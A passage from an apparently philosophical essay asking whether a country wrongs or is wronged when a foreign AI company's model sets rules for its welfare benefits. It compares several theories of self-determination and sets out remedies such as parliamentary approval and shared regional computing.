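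Those rules can matter a great deal. Suppose 400,000 people a year apply for disability benefit, and 4 per cent of them have lost a medical record. The company updates the model so that it refuses these claims instead of asking for other evidence. The company has a good reason, since the change reduces fraud, but 16,000 people a year lose their claims under a rule that nobody in the country made.

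| Account | Does the arrangement wrong the people? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mill's | No, while they can leave | Citizens and officials stop thinking about public questions |
| Instrumental | No, while it works better than anything they could run | The service gets worse and nobody can correct it |
| Procedural (Ypi) | Close: they accepted the terms but have no equal say in the rules | They gain such a say |
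| Associative (Stilz) | Close: not if most people knowingly affirm it | The public learns, or does not learn, who sets the rules |
| Renzo's | Close: outsiders make some public decisions, with Parliament's permission | Parliament can no longer overrule them |
| Recognition (Berlin, Fanon) | No | The company treats them as unfit to set their own rules |

Ypi objects to terms that are imposed and to terms that are unequal. Nobody imposed these terms, but agreement does not make them equal, as the example of the contented slave showed. The company could reply that it sells a service and has not formed a political association with anyone. That is a good reply about the tutoring, which parents could supplement or ignore, but a weaker one about the benefits, because claimants have nowhere else to apply and a company that decides which of them the state will pay is doing part of the state's work.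 Ypi's account seems to imply that the 16,000 have a complaint, and perhaps so does everyone who might need the benefit.

Stilz cares whether citizens can see their institutions as their own. They might like the new welfare office because it replies within a day, without knowing that a foreign company wrote some of its rules. Their support would then count for less. If they knew and still approved, Stilz would have little objection, because people affirm many institutions whose details they leave to experts.

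Renzo's account is the hardest to apply. He thinks a community's decisions must come from its own members, but he also allows members to support a leader who decides for them. A parliament that asks a foreign company to fill in the details, reads the results and changes what it dislikes is still the author of its policy, much as a minister is the author of a speech someone else drafted. It stops being the author if it cannot read the rules, or if the civil servants who understood the old system have retired and nobody can replace the model. While the contract lasts, it also gives the company something like the legal right to control that Renzo associates with colonial rulers.

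On balance, the people of this country have a limited complaint about the benefit rules and none, so far, about the rest. They should address it first to their own parliament, which gave away a decision that voters had entrusted to it. The company shares the blame if it insisted on terms that made the rules secret or the contract hard to leave. This is a much smaller wrong than colonial rule, because at the next election voters can choose a government that will do something about it.

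### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose first that the country has an open-weight substitute, which it has tested and can run on its own computers. Everything else stays the same, and it still uses the foreign company's better model. The company now has to take objections seriously because it could lose the customer. Mill's worry about leaving largely disappears. The complaint about the rules is weaker but remains, because 16,000 people still lose their claims until somebody acts. The substitute would also have built-in rules, and officials would have to find and change those they disliked.

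The country might instead have a vote on the rules but no substitute. If this means that no rule takes effect until its own parliament approves it, both Ypi and Renzo should be satisfied. The European Union does something similar with company accounts. A private board in London writes the standards, but each one binds European companies only after the EU endorses it, and in 2004 the EU endorsed one only in part. If "a vote" means one vote among fifty customer countries, the country has equal terms but may lose every time. It would be like the Libyans in Stilz's invented example, who get the right to vote in French elections when France annexes Libya but cannot decide anything as Libyans. In either case the company could still withdraw the model.

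Finally, suppose that the original arrangement stands but the company's government can order it to suspend or alter the service. The company's good intentions then guarantee very little, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. Though the country could have foreseen this risk, it agreed only to deal with a company it had reason to trust, not to let a foreign government decide whether its courts can schedule hearings. As with Hirschman's trading partners, the foreign government may not even need to make a threat, because ministers who fear for the welfare office may avoid offending it. Of the three changes, this one brings the arrangement closest to alien rule. It counts against the arrangement on every account in the table except perhaps recognition, since a government can make threats without thinking the people incapable.

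### Does this condemn all trade?

Even if an agreed purchase can wrong a people, importing wheat or medicine need not, just as one can object to debt bondage without objecting to mortgages. A borrower who can sell the house and repay the bank is in a different position from one who must work for his creditor until he dies, although both signed a contract. The four questions about reach, exit costs, discretion and direction help distinguish worrying cases of trade from others in the same way. Importing wheat from several countries, for example, raises no concern on any of them.

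Some trade does raise concern. A foreign company with the world's only supply of insulin would not decide a country's laws, but the company's home government could change almost any of them by threatening to withhold the insulin. The argument covers this case, but that is not an objection to it, because most people would think such a country was already in danger, however willingly it had bought the insulin.

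A better version of the objection is that governments have always relied on rules made by foreigners, such as medical guidelines and engineering codes. But these rules change only when someone in the country adopts a new edition, and any competent official can read them. A government gives up more of the decision when it relies on an AI model that its maker can alter overnight and that nobody can fully read. This difference is a matter of degree, and a model whose version stays fixed for the length of the contract would be much more like an engineering code.

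### What each remedy would repair

Guterres's fund would mainly improve the consent that countries give. A ministry with a few trained people and some computers can test suppliers' claims, adapt an open model and negotiate with more knowledge. But the fund would not give a country any say in the rules of the models it bought.

Shared computing would make withdrawal easier. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Members of a pool could run open-weight models without a foreign company's cloud. They would still need foreign chips and depend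 on whichever member housed the machines, but they would have a vote on how the pool was run.

Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that Guterres has also called for "locked-in access" for developing countries. This would presumably protect them from sudden cut-offs if the governments that can order cut-offs agreed to be bound. Without such an agreement, a company's government could overrule its promise of access. Even with guaranteed access, the supplier would still set the rules, and countries might accept more dependence because it would be safer.

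A country can do several things without waiting for a summit. It can require Parliament to approve any rule that affects who gets a benefit, which answers the complaint of the 16,000. It can publish the rules so that citizens know what they are supporting. It can sign shorter contracts and hold a fresh vote before each renewal, which would give later voters the choice their predecessors had if the country has kept its own copies of the data. It can also have its civil servants decide 5 per cent of claims without the model. At 20,000 claims a year, this would cost money and annoy some applicants, but it would show how often the model and the officials disagree, and some people in the country would still know how to do the work.
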